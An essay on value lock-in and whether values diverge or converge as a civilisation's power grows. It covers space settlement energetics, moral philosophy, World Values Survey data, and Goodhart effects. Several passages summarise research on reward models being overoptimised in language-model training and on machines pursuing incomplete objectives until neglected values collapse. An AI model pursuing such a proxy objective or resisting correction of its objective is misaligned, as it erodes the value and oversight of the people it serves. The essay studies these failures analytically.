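# Value Lock-in and the Widening Range of Possible Futures

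## What greater control over matter and energy makes possible

Macrostrategy is the study of the events and choices that could shape a civilisation's whole long-run future. One of its central questions is how much a civilisation's goals matter as its power grows. In a society that can do little more than farm and heal, some people hold that a good life consists of pleasant experience, some that it consists of getting what one wants, and others that knowledge, friendship and beauty are good in themselves. They may disagree for generations without acting very differently, because more food and less disease serve all of these ideals.

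If people could design minds and rebuild planets, they could act on the same disagreement the farmers had. Those who think experience is what matters could fill a planet with beings in permanent bliss that know nothing and love no one. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, call such beings "happiness machines" and point out that someone who cares about knowledge and friendship could see that planet as the loss of almost everything worth having.

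If power makes values matter more in this way, it is important to know whether values will diverge or converge as people grow richer and more capable, whether the goals that prevail could stay dominant for millions of years, and whether anyone should use the resources of space, save them or leave them alone. Most of the reasoning about these questions is philosophical, but it rests on some physical premises.

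### How the range of options grows and shrinks

A civilisation's option space is the set of states of the world that it could bring about with the knowledge, tools and resources it has at a given time. No society in 1600 could have eradicated smallpox, but in the twentieth century a world without the disease was within humanity's option space. The term covers everything a civilisation could bring about, whether or not it will or should.

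Knowledge and energy widen the range of things people can do, while using resources irreversibly narrows it, and very often the same act does both. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. Burning a tonne of fossil fuel lets people do something today that they otherwise could not, but nobody can burn that tonne again or make it into anything else.

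On a larger scale, *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a future society could take the planet Mercury apart and turn half of its mass into solar collectors around the Sun. This would give the society a far larger power supply than any in history and many new options, but it would destroy the planet. Anyone who later wanted to keep Mercury as a scientific record, use its material for a better project, or leave it as it was could no longer do so.

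So more capacity does not always mean more open choices. A single lost option can matter more than a million new ones if it was the one people would, on reflection, have wanted. The swarm of collectors may open more possibilities than the loss of one barren planet closes, but counting possibilities is a poor way to judge whether the builders are better off.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes "technological maturity", the hypothetical point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could. After that point, knowledge would add no further options. If the society had also claimed every resource within its reach, it could only use up what it already had.

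All this gives some reason to keep options open for their own sake, at least while nobody knows which is best. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) proposes that people aim first at "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a society would plausibly still have many futures open to it.

### The physical scale

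According to the Energy Institute, the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 trillion watts. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much. In one second it emits as much energy as the world would use in about 600,000 years at the 2025 rate.

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by the power they could use, with levels for a planet, a star and a galaxy. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) adds a lowest level for Mesopotamia at the dawn of writing and a highest level for the "affectable universe", which is everything a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach. The power figures below are Ord's, except for the 2025 figure, which is calculated from the Energy Institute's total.

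| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of world energy use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamia at the dawn of writing | about 10⁸ | about 1/200,000 |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 10,000 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |
| All the stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| All the stars of the affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 2 × 10³³ |

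The affectable universe has an edge because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves here today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46.4 billion for the edge of the observable universe, so fewer than 5% of the observable galaxies are within reach. That is still about 20 billion galaxies, though the number falls slightly each year. The figure is rough, because Ord calculates 17.5 billion from an estimate of the density of galaxies and then rounds up because nobody knows the density well. The figure also depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. If that model is badly wrong, the edge may be somewhere else or may not exist.

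These are upper bounds, and a civilisation might fall far short of them. The volume that ships can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or plasma spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be useless too. But starlight is a small part of the energy in ordinary matter. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter that falls into a black hole through the disk around it releases 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could exploit this would have far more energy than the table shows.

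### What physics permits and what anyone can build

The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens, led Armstrong and Sandberg to study how hard it would be to reach those galaxies. The easier the journey is, the harder it is to explain the lack of any sign of them.

Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power a mine, which supplies material for more collectors in orbit around the Sun, and those collectors power faster mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet, and that each batch of material takes five years to process and put in place. Because mining keeps speeding up, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

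The finished cloud of collectors, called a Dyson swarm, then powers electromagnetic launchers that fire probes straight to the target galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself using local rock. If the rocket uses a fusion engine to brake from 80% of the speed of light, the probe must weigh about 15 tonnes, nearly all of which is the rocket.

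The six hours in the title come from this fusion case. At 80% of light speed, the probes could reach 762 million galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg send two to each in case one hits a grain of dust. The launches take 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that, so collecting enough energy takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours. Antimatter rockets would allow probes of only 5 kilograms, launched at 99% of light speed towards 4.13 billion galaxies, and the energy would take a little over two hours to collect.

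Even this larger number is well below Ord's 20 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and a coasting probe slows as space expands, so it never gets as far as light would.

Six hours is a slightly misleading measure of the energy required, because the swarm that would supply it does not exist. At the 2025 rate of supply, the world would need more than two billion years to produce the same energy. The figure also depends heavily on the size of the payload. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit for a self-copying machine, and with that payload the fusion launches would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output.

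Armstrong and Sandberg call their argument exploratory engineering, the search for techniques that fit known physics and that people could plausibly master. They concede that the first condition is much easier to check than the second. To get from the first to the second, they assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever happens in nature, and that machines will be able to take over any task that anyone can perform. The 30-gram figure rests on an assumption of this sort. They have no blueprint for the machine, but because a one-gram acorn can build an oak that makes more acorns, they think a somewhat heavier machine with artificial intelligence and manipulator arms is a reasonable guess. They regard their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest in the design. With ten times as many large dust particles, it would be hard to get beyond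 the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together with the Milky Way.

The calculation makes it hard to argue that the laws of physics, or a shortage of energy, will keep a long-lived civilisation at home. It is much weaker evidence that anyone will ever build these things, and it does not show when they might. But the arguments about values depend only on the rough size of the numbers. Even a civilisation that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have some 20 million times the power people have now.

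### What people want and what matters

Whether greater control over matter and energy would make the future good depends on the goals it serves, and philosophers disagree about both what "good" means and which things are good. Moral realists, as MacAskill defines the position, believe in objective facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, while anti-realists deny this. MacAskill suggests that the two sides can still discuss the future in much the same terms. Where a realist refers to the correct moral view, an anti-realist can refer to the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection.

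Realists and anti-realists can therefore both use the phrase "what matters". Realists use it to mean what is good regardless of opinion, and they expect one answer for everybody. Anti-realists use it to mean what a person would endorse after the kind of reflection she herself accepts as authoritative, so they have to allow that each person may have a different answer.

Differences between people's values are separate from the gap between what people want and what matters, which can stay wide even when everyone agrees. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that slavery and the subjugation of women rested on prevailing moral beliefs, and that the wrong was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. Conversely, two people's values can differ greatly while one of them is exactly right. Evidence that values are converging therefore doesn't by itself show that they are converging on anything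 worthwhile.

For an anti-realist, the gap between what people want and what matters is the gap between what each person wants today and what she would want after reflection. Technology could hide this gap without closing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that future people will engineer their own preferences to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Such people would have what they want, though their earlier selves might have been appalled.

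People also differ over how much quantity matters. On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value at any scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, on this view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left every other galaxy empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, which they define as one at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as resources increase. As an invented example, suppose each flourishing galaxy closed half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. One galaxy would then achieve half of all possible value and ten would achieve 99.9% of it, so leaving the other galaxies empty would lose almost nothing.

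Forethought, following Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines value lock-in as an event after which powerful actors will, with high probability, only ever hold values from a much smaller set than before. Lock-in can happen while the range of available options is still growing, because it limits what powerful actors will choose rather than what they could do. Proposed mechanisms range from rulers who never die to institutions that machines enforce.

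There are four main views about which goals will shape the long-run future, and a person can consistently accept parts of several. On the divergence view, people agree today largely because health and wealth serve almost any goal, and this agreement will break down as technology lets them pursue their ultimate goals directly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* partly supports this view. Those who hold the convergence view expect knowledge, wealth and reflection to bring people's values closer together, and perhaps closer to what matters. On the compromise view, people's values need not converge, because a civilisation with enough resources and a working system of trade can give most parties most of what they want. On the selection view, competition favours the goals of whichever groups grow, spread and defend themselves best, and those goals last regardless of what people would have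 preferred.

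## Why goals that agree today may part as power grows

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. Forethought points out that much of what looks like moral disagreement is disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different effects. Defenders of the divergence view accept that people agree, but they don't conclude that humanity shares its basic values, and their explanation of the agreement gives no reason to expect it to last.

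### Agreement about means

Philosophers hold three rival views of what makes a life good. Hedonists count only conscious experience, preference-satisfaction theorists count getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists also value things such as knowledge, friendship and beauty for their own sake.

Suppose a doctor cures a child of malaria. A hedonist approves because the child is no longer in pain, a preference theorist because she can now do what she wants, and an objective-list theorist because she can go back to her school and her friends. None of them has to think that health is good in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this kind of agreement a contingent fact about the present world. People usually help one another by providing money, education or health, which are useful for almost anything. The objective goods that people say they want also usually make them feel better.

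Technology could end this agreement in two ways. People could reach a point where they can't improve the shared goods any further, since someone already cured of a disease gains nothing from a second cure. They could also learn to achieve their goals directly, without the usual means. For example, a being designed for permanent bliss would not need schooling or money, or perhaps even a body that could fall ill.

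Forethought describes how the theories would then disagree even about a single life. As people redesign a life to be increasingly pleasurable, it may come to resemble one undifferentiated state of bliss, with ever fewer meaningful preferences. A preference theorist who welcomed the early changes would see less and less value in the later ones, and might come to think that each one made the life worse. Conversely, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if only experience matters, a civilisation full of striving, understanding and love could be wasting resources that might have supported many more beings in bliss.

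Whole programmes of reform can also diverge. Forethought imagines followers of two moral views each listing the improvements they would make to the world in order of priority, starting with curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty. The lists may match for many items, perhaps far beyond what people can do today. But if the two groups disagree about what is ultimately valuable, the lists will eventually differ, and from that point pursuing a near-best future by one group's standards may rule out a near-best future by the other's.

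People could go on agreeing that more matter and energy would be better long after they had stopped agreeing about anything else, because both are useful for making bliss, satisfying desires and building libraries. But that agreement doesn't help them decide what to do with a planet, because a planet that one group has converted to its own use is no longer available to the others.

Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. People who act on unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade or cooperate with their neighbours. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890. That year, under heavy pressure from the US federal government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, so the pressure seems to have changed beliefs as well as behaviour. A group powerful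 enough to ignore its neighbours, or living in another star system, would feel much less of this pressure. Open-ended moral reflection could drive people even further apart, although some philosophers expect it to bring them closer together.

The extent of today's agreement is easy to exaggerate. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on a pro-life view the world's 70 million or more abortions a year are a catastrophe with over a hundred times as many victims as homicide, while many other people see no catastrophe. Still, the argument from shared means requires only that much of the agreement people do have concerns useful things rather than final ends, and the malaria case makes that hard to deny. The argument also assumes that people will use their power to pursue final ends in pure form, and this premise is weaker. Most people care about pleasure, friendship and getting what they want,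 and they have no obvious reason to build a planet that contains only one of these.

### Moral systems that match in familiar cases

That mixed concern may itself be unstable, as Alexander argued in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay on how concepts fail in extreme cases. He begins with research on happiness, where the ranking of countries depends on the question asked. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are.

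Everyone agrees that a rich man who spends his days hiking and playing with his children is happier than a prisoner in constant pain, so Alexander doesn't conclude that happiness is an empty idea. A child learns the word from clear cases like these, where good feelings, satisfaction and meaning all go together, so she never learns which of them the word refers to. She will still have an opinion about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans, but a friend who learned the word from the same examples may disagree. They might give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that they have different concepts.

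He thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put moral rules first all agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because nobody would have taken seriously a moral system that failed on such cases. But with unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a believer might spend eternity singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

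Alexander then doubts his own title. Two people chosen for the strongest arm and the strongest grip would both be very strong, but to the believer a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination, not the second-best outcome. Alexander therefore offers another comparison, the railway map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling within that stretch can board any train. Beyond it, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

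The same split occurs within individuals. Alexander describes his own moral sense as an instruction to follow every train line at once, which works as far as West Oakland, where the lines diverge. Past that point, any train he takes will leave him far from something he cares about. So someone with mixed values cannot simply carry on as before when her powers grow. She has to decide how much friendship to give up for how much pleasure, a trade-off she has never faced on this scale, and two people with the same mixture of concerns today may decide differently.

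Alexander thinks this is a problem only for subjectivists like himself, who hold that morality depends on our own conception of it. He tells ethical naturalists, who believe that natural facts settle what is right, to "just do the thing that's actually ethical". That seems too quick, because a naturalist can be sure that one moral theory is correct and still not know which. Nearly all her evidence, including her confidence that theft is wrong, comes from cases where the theories agree.

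Alexander argues by analogy and doesn't measure how closely moral systems agree today or how fast they diverge. The conclusion also depends on which analogy fits. A future that other people choose would be somewhat disappointing if moral views are like arm and grip strength, but it could be dreadful if they are like the railway lines. A little mathematics helps show what would have to be true in each case.

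### Choosing from more and more options

Alexander took the statistical idea from Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014). The person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip, because many more people have slightly weaker arms and one of them is likely to have an exceptional grip.

Here is an invented example of how much value this can lose. Let W be how much the people in charge want an option, and let V be its true value. (W and V could also be the values of two different people, only one of whom gets to choose.) Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they have a correlation of 0.9. The people in charge look at a number of randomly drawn options and choose the one with the highest W.

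| Options to choose from | Expected W of the choice | Expected V of the choice | Shortfall in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 5.48 | 0.61 |

Because W and V have the same distribution, a chooser who looked only at V would obtain the amount in the W column. The shortfall is the difference. It grows slowly with the number of options, and going from a thousand options to a billion does not quite double it. As the number of options grows, the chance that the same option ranks first on both measures shrinks towards zero.

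But V keeps rising, and on average the choosers always get 90% of what they could have had. Because of the correlation, an option that scores W has an expected true value of 0.9 × W, with a standard deviation of 0.44 around that figure. The percentage depends on counting the average option as zero. If zero were extinction, ten standard deviations below the average option, the share would be about 98% with a thousand options and would fall slowly towards 90% as the number of options grew.

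In this model, then, giving more power to people whose goals are slightly wrong still makes the outcome better. Whether a 10% loss matters depends on how value grows with resources. On the linear view, losing a tenth of the value of a fully settled universe is as bad as leaving two billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies empty, whereas on a bounded view it might hardly matter.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional Goodhart effect. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the regressional case, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant think only an exact measure can avoid this.

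### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring 90% figure depends on the shape of the bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. In an equivalent version of the model, each option's score is its true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.48. Huge errors are then extremely unlikely, so the highest scores come from options that are both very good and somewhat overrated.

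Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the outcome is completely different if errors have much heavier tails than true value. They were studying the training of language models, in which a "reward model" gives each answer a score in place of a human judge, but the theorem holds for any choice made by a flawed score. Let the score be V + X, where X is an error independent of V, and keep only the options that score at least t. As t rises without limit, the expected V of the options that remain goes back to the average V of all options, provided that three conditions hold:

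- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, so the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely as one error to exceed a very high level. (In other words, when two errors have an enormous total, a single enormous error is almost always responsible.)
- The tail of V is thinner than that of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, for some p greater than 1, tᵖ times the probability that V exceeds t, divided by the probability that X exceeds t, tends to zero.

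The proof divides the high scorers by their true value. Options with a very bad V are rare because they need an even larger error to reach the threshold. Options with V close to t are also rare, since V has the thinner tail. Combinations of a fairly large V and a fairly large X are less likely than a single very large error. That leaves options with an ordinary V. Because the tail of X is nearly flat near t, a slightly better V hardly improves their chance of passing. The options that pass are therefore an almost random sample of ordinary options that were greatly overrated.

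An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose V is standard normal, and X is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. About one option in 90 scores at least 5, and the expected V of those options is about 0.77, which is 29% of what selecting the same proportion of options by V would give. Only one option in 27,000 scores at least 30, and the expected V of those options is 0.10, or about 2% of what selection by V would give. Raising the threshold from 5 to 30 therefore loses most of the gain in V.

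Kwa and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction. If the tail of the error is thinner than any exponential curve, and V is independent of the error and has no upper limit, then the expected V of the winners grows without limit as the threshold rises. Which result applies therefore depends on the tails, and there is little evidence about them. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous case, in the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text. We can't infer from this how far one moral outlook strays from another.

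Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of a given amount of resources are probably far better than almost all other uses, much as a few cities are far larger than the rest. If so, moral value itself has a heavy tail, and the theorem may not apply, because it requires V to have a much thinner tail than the error. Consider a woman and a man whose values both have heavy tails. From his point of view, whatever only she values is an error in her scoring, and its tail may be about as heavy as that of the things they both value. In that case, roughly half the options she rates most highly would also be excellent by his values, and the other half would be ordinary. He would do far worse than 90%, but much better than the theorem's conditions would imply.

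The assumption of independence matters just as much, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems to fail in practice. Suppose that people judge outstanding and terrible options perfectly but make large, unbiased errors about middling ones. Nearly every extreme score will then go to an overrated middling option, even though the errors have light tails. Judging the outstanding options more accurately makes the outcome worse, because those options are no longer sometimes overrated too.

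### When true value falls

Selection does not leave people worse off than a random choice would in any of these cases, and it cannot do so when errors are independent. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix on the same theorem, contains a short proof. For any given error, an option can reach the threshold only if its V is high enough, and discarding low values of V cannot reduce the average. The appendix also shows how this guarantee fails once errors and true value are linked. If the most harmful options are also the hardest to judge, the highest scores may go to terrible options that people have overrated, even though the judges are right on average.

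Manheim and Garrabrant call a wider family of such failures the extremal Goodhart effect. Selecting for a measure pushes the world into a region where the measure's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Sometimes people have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, and terms too small to notice there become large elsewhere. In other cases the underlying process changes. For example, winds speed up with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is exactly right for low altitudes fails higher up. Alexander's railway lines illustrate an effect of this sort.

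The relationship can change when people start to sacrifice something they ignore to get more of what they want. In a second invented example, a world starts with one unit each of two goods, a and b, and its true value is ln a + ln b. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, and that losing nearly all of either good is a disaster. The people in charge care only about a, and they can convert each unit of b into three units of a. If they convert a fraction c of b, then a = 1 + 3c and b = 1 − c.

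| Fraction of b converted | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.99 |
| 0.99 | 3.97 | 0.01 | −3.23 |

At first, converting b into a is an improvement by anyone's standards, because b is plentiful and the exchange rate is good. True value peaks when a third of b is gone, returns to its starting level at two-thirds, and then falls without limit as the last of b disappears. The people in charge see only steady progress, because a rises throughout.

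The rows differ in power. If their tools could convert no more than a third of b, someone who cared about both goods could watch them for centuries and find nothing to object to. Their good record would be no evidence of what they would do with better tools.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in the objective she gives a machine. The model assumes that once the machine reaches the limits of what is possible, it can increase one feature only by reducing another. If the machine settles on a final state, every feature left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and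 community wellbeing, but they tell the system to pursue only the first two because these are easier to measure. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then drops, and the same happens if they choose any other pair of the four features.

Neglecting some of what people care about doesn't guarantee disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can become arbitrarily large, whatever incomplete objective the machine has, if and only if every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad and at least one neglected feature can fall low enough. When the first condition holds, it is usually because of diminishing returns, meaning that each further increase in a feature matters less to people relative to the resources it requires.

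The two-good world shows how sensitive the result is to this. If true value were √a + √b, returns would still diminish, but true value would peak with two-thirds of b converted and be back at its starting level when all of b was gone. If true value were simply a + b, total conversion would be the best outcome. The disaster therefore depends on the assumption that nothing can make up for the loss of b. That assumption is plausible if b is freedom from torture, but much less plausible if b is the number of barren asteroids.

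The other important assumption is that people are already at the limits of what is possible. They are not yet, and much economic progress has come from knowledge that let people have more of several good things at once. Such gains would end at technological maturity, when nothing useful remained to be discovered. The conflict between goals would therefore be sharpest for the most powerful civilisations, as the divergence view implies.

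### Four claims about divergence

"Values diverge as power grows" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one is often taken as an argument for all.

| Claim | Assumptions that would make it true | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The best options differ | Imperfect agreement that persists among the best options, and many options | With a correlation of 0.9, one option is ever less likely to come top on both measures |
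| The absolute gap grows | True value has no ceiling within reach, and errors grow along with scores | The shortfall rises from 0.32 to 0.49 |
| The share obtained falls | Errors have heavier tails than true value, or depend on it in an unlucky way | The share drops from 29% to 2% |
| True value falls below its starting level | People pay for what they want with something that matters and has no good substitute, or they overrate harmful options | Value is negative once more than two-thirds of b is gone |

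The claim that the best options differ is very secure, because hedonists and objective-list theorists, each free to design anything, would be very unlikely to arrive at the same design. The claim that the gap keeps growing is less secure, because the gap cannot keep growing if value has a ceiling and both sides come close to it. The claim that the share falls depends on facts about errors that nobody has measured.

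Whether true value would fall below its present level depends a good deal on what people convert. If hedonists turn a lifeless planet into a home for happiness machines, an objective-list theorist loses the libraries that might have stood there, but nothing she now has. If they convert the Earth, she also loses the people and libraries already on it. An environmentalist who values untouched planets loses existing value in both cases. As far as anyone knows, most resources in the reachable universe are lifeless, so for most moral views the larger danger is a future far less good than it could have been, rather than one worse than today.

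### Designed options and corrected aims

An obvious objection to the statistical argument is that people don't pick their futures at random. They design what they want, usually by making small changes to what they already have.

This result does not require randomness. Suppose that an option is a bundle of many features, that each side adds up the features with its own weights, and that a designer can go equally far in any direction. If the two sets of weights line up as closely as before, the design that is best by W still gives exactly 90% of the best V.

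On the other hand, the shape of the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a designer has a fixed budget to divide between two goods. One side gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the amounts of the two goods varied independently and equally across random bundles, the two sides' ratings would have a correlation of 0.92. But whichever side designs the world will spend the whole budget on its favourite good, and the other side will get only two-thirds of the value it could have had. A deliberate designer picks an extreme that random variation would seldom reach, so the objection can strengthen the divergence view.

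A better objection is that people change their aims as they see the results. In the two-good world, suppose that the people in charge check the results after converting each tenth of b, and that by then they have come to care about both goods. They will see true value rise for three steps, notice a small drop at the fourth and stop there with 0.28, almost all of the possible 0.29. If they had converted all of b in one step, there would have been none left to save by the time they saw the result.

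Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion for their machine. The person can guarantee steady improvement if she keeps resetting the objective to the features she cares about most at that moment. She can reach the best possible state if she instead names the features she cares about most and least at each step, and the machine leaves every other feature untouched. For steady improvement to be guaranteed, the machine must change the world slowly compared with the time she takes to react, and it must not interfere with her ability to change its objective. It also must not destroy anything without using it for the objective, since otherwise the only safe course is to switch it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals that instead limit how hard a system can pursue a faulty objective. In the two-good world, that would mean capping how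 much of b anyone could convert.

A civilisation that gained power rapidly might not meet the condition about speed. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury, growth is so fast that most of the planet is taken apart in the last four of 31 years. People who began to have doubts after 25 years would find most of the planet still there, but would have very little time to act on their doubts.

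Correction also requires somebody to recognise a mistake. We can reasonably hope for this when people want things they wouldn't endorse on reflection, but recognising mistakes doesn't help when two people simply have different goals. A hedonist looking at a planet full of bliss sees that her plan has worked. People who would have preferred the libraries can change the outcome only by persuading her, trading with her, or stopping her.

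## Why knowledge and wealth may bring values together

The hedonist who is pleased with her planet of bliss could still be wrong about what matters. If she is, on the convergence view, knowledge and reflection would help her discover her mistake and bring her closer to those who wanted libraries. Wealth would help too, because people who have met their own needs are freer to care about other things.

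### Errors that knowledge could remove

If people disagree about euthanasia only because they disagree about its effects, a good enough study could settle the dispute. Forethought adds that some disputes could be settled because one side has reasoned badly from principles both sides share, and would see the mistake once someone pointed it out. If most moral disagreement comes from ignorance and bad reasoning, a civilisation that knows more should agree more, without anyone having to give up a basic value.

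Reasoning might change basic values too. In *The expanding circle*, Singer argues that altruism began as a genetic drive to protect kin and neighbours and has grown into an ethic that people consciously choose and apply ever more widely. Someone who has to justify her conduct to her whole community cannot simply say that it benefits her, so she learns to give reasons that count everyone's interests alike. She then finds it hard to explain why those reasons should not also cover people outside her community. In *Outsiders*, Singer points out that thinkers in many times and places found it obvious that people owe more to members of their own race or religion, whereas ethicists today find this much less obvious. He takes this as a reason to distrust similar intuitions about fellow citizens.

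Some moral realists expect this process to end in agreement. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), argued that the best versions of three rival traditions condemn the same acts. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and consequentialists ask what would have the best results. Parfit also thought people would hold similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. But even if he was right about the three traditions, they agree only about which acts are wrong. That could leave open which of two permissible futures is better, a question anyone deciding what to do with an empty planet would have to answer.

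Nobody has come close to Parfit's ideal conditions. In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. They expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated processes of reflection, each covering millions of years.

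More knowledge could also uncover disagreements that ignorance had hidden. Suppose a hedonist and an environmentalist both oppose draining a marsh because they believe it would flood the town. If a survey shows that it wouldn't, the hedonist may change sides while the environmentalist keeps defending the marsh for its own sake. So although many disputes are about facts, people who knew all the facts might still disagree.

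### Moral progress as evidence

The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), treats the history of moral opinion as evidence that objective moral truths exist and that people are discovering them. His list of changes, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, includes attitudes to war, slavery, torture, execution, women's suffrage and colonisation. Huemer claims that the trend towards liberal values has lasted for millennia, sped up in the last two centuries and affected virtually every country, and he finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Sceptics say that genes and culture shape our moral emotions without tracking any objective truth. Huemer replies that sceptics cannot explain why values have become more liberal across so many issues, whereas a realist can explain it by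 saying that liberalism is correct.

*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) argues that anti-realists can explain the history better than realists can. Forethought describes several explanations that don't require anyone to have discovered moral truths. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could easily not have happened, for example if China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal values may also help industrial societies prosper, an advantage that could disappear once human labour had no economic value. Or countries may have conformed to one another to keep the peace and make trade easier. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect the trend to continue in a far richer world.

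People who judge the past by present standards will also tend to see improvement, whatever those standards are. Forethought illustrates this with Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends standing along a beach at sunset, each of whom sees the line of glinting water pointing straight at her.

On some moral views, the last two centuries would not count as steady progress. Total utilitarians, who want to maximize the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, might regret the fall in family size. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Utilitarians could also point to mass imprisonment and the growth of factory farming.

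Even if past progress was real, what drove it may not solve the problems that remain. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of those things. Future engineers might design digital minds that never complain about their servitude, and people who never come into existence can't object to never existing.

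Animals offer a partial test of Singer's explanation. If reasoning widens moral concern by itself, that concern should extend to creatures that cannot campaign for themselves. To some extent it has, since many people now think the suffering of farm animals matters. But factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. So moral reasoning can apparently change people's opinions without changing their behaviour, at least when they would have to give up something they value.

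### Surveys of actual values

Historical examples are easy to cherry-pick, so it helps to look at surveys that repeat the same questions over time. The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of adults since 1981. Forethought cites it for a broad trend in which people tend to shift from traditional to secular values, and from concern with survival to self-expression, as societies industrialise and then move into knowledge-based work.

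If all countries moved along this path at the same speed, the differences between them would stay the same. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev measured those differences in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). They used 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave of the survey, with 406,185 respondents from 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. Between 1981 and 2022, the variation in national averages grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

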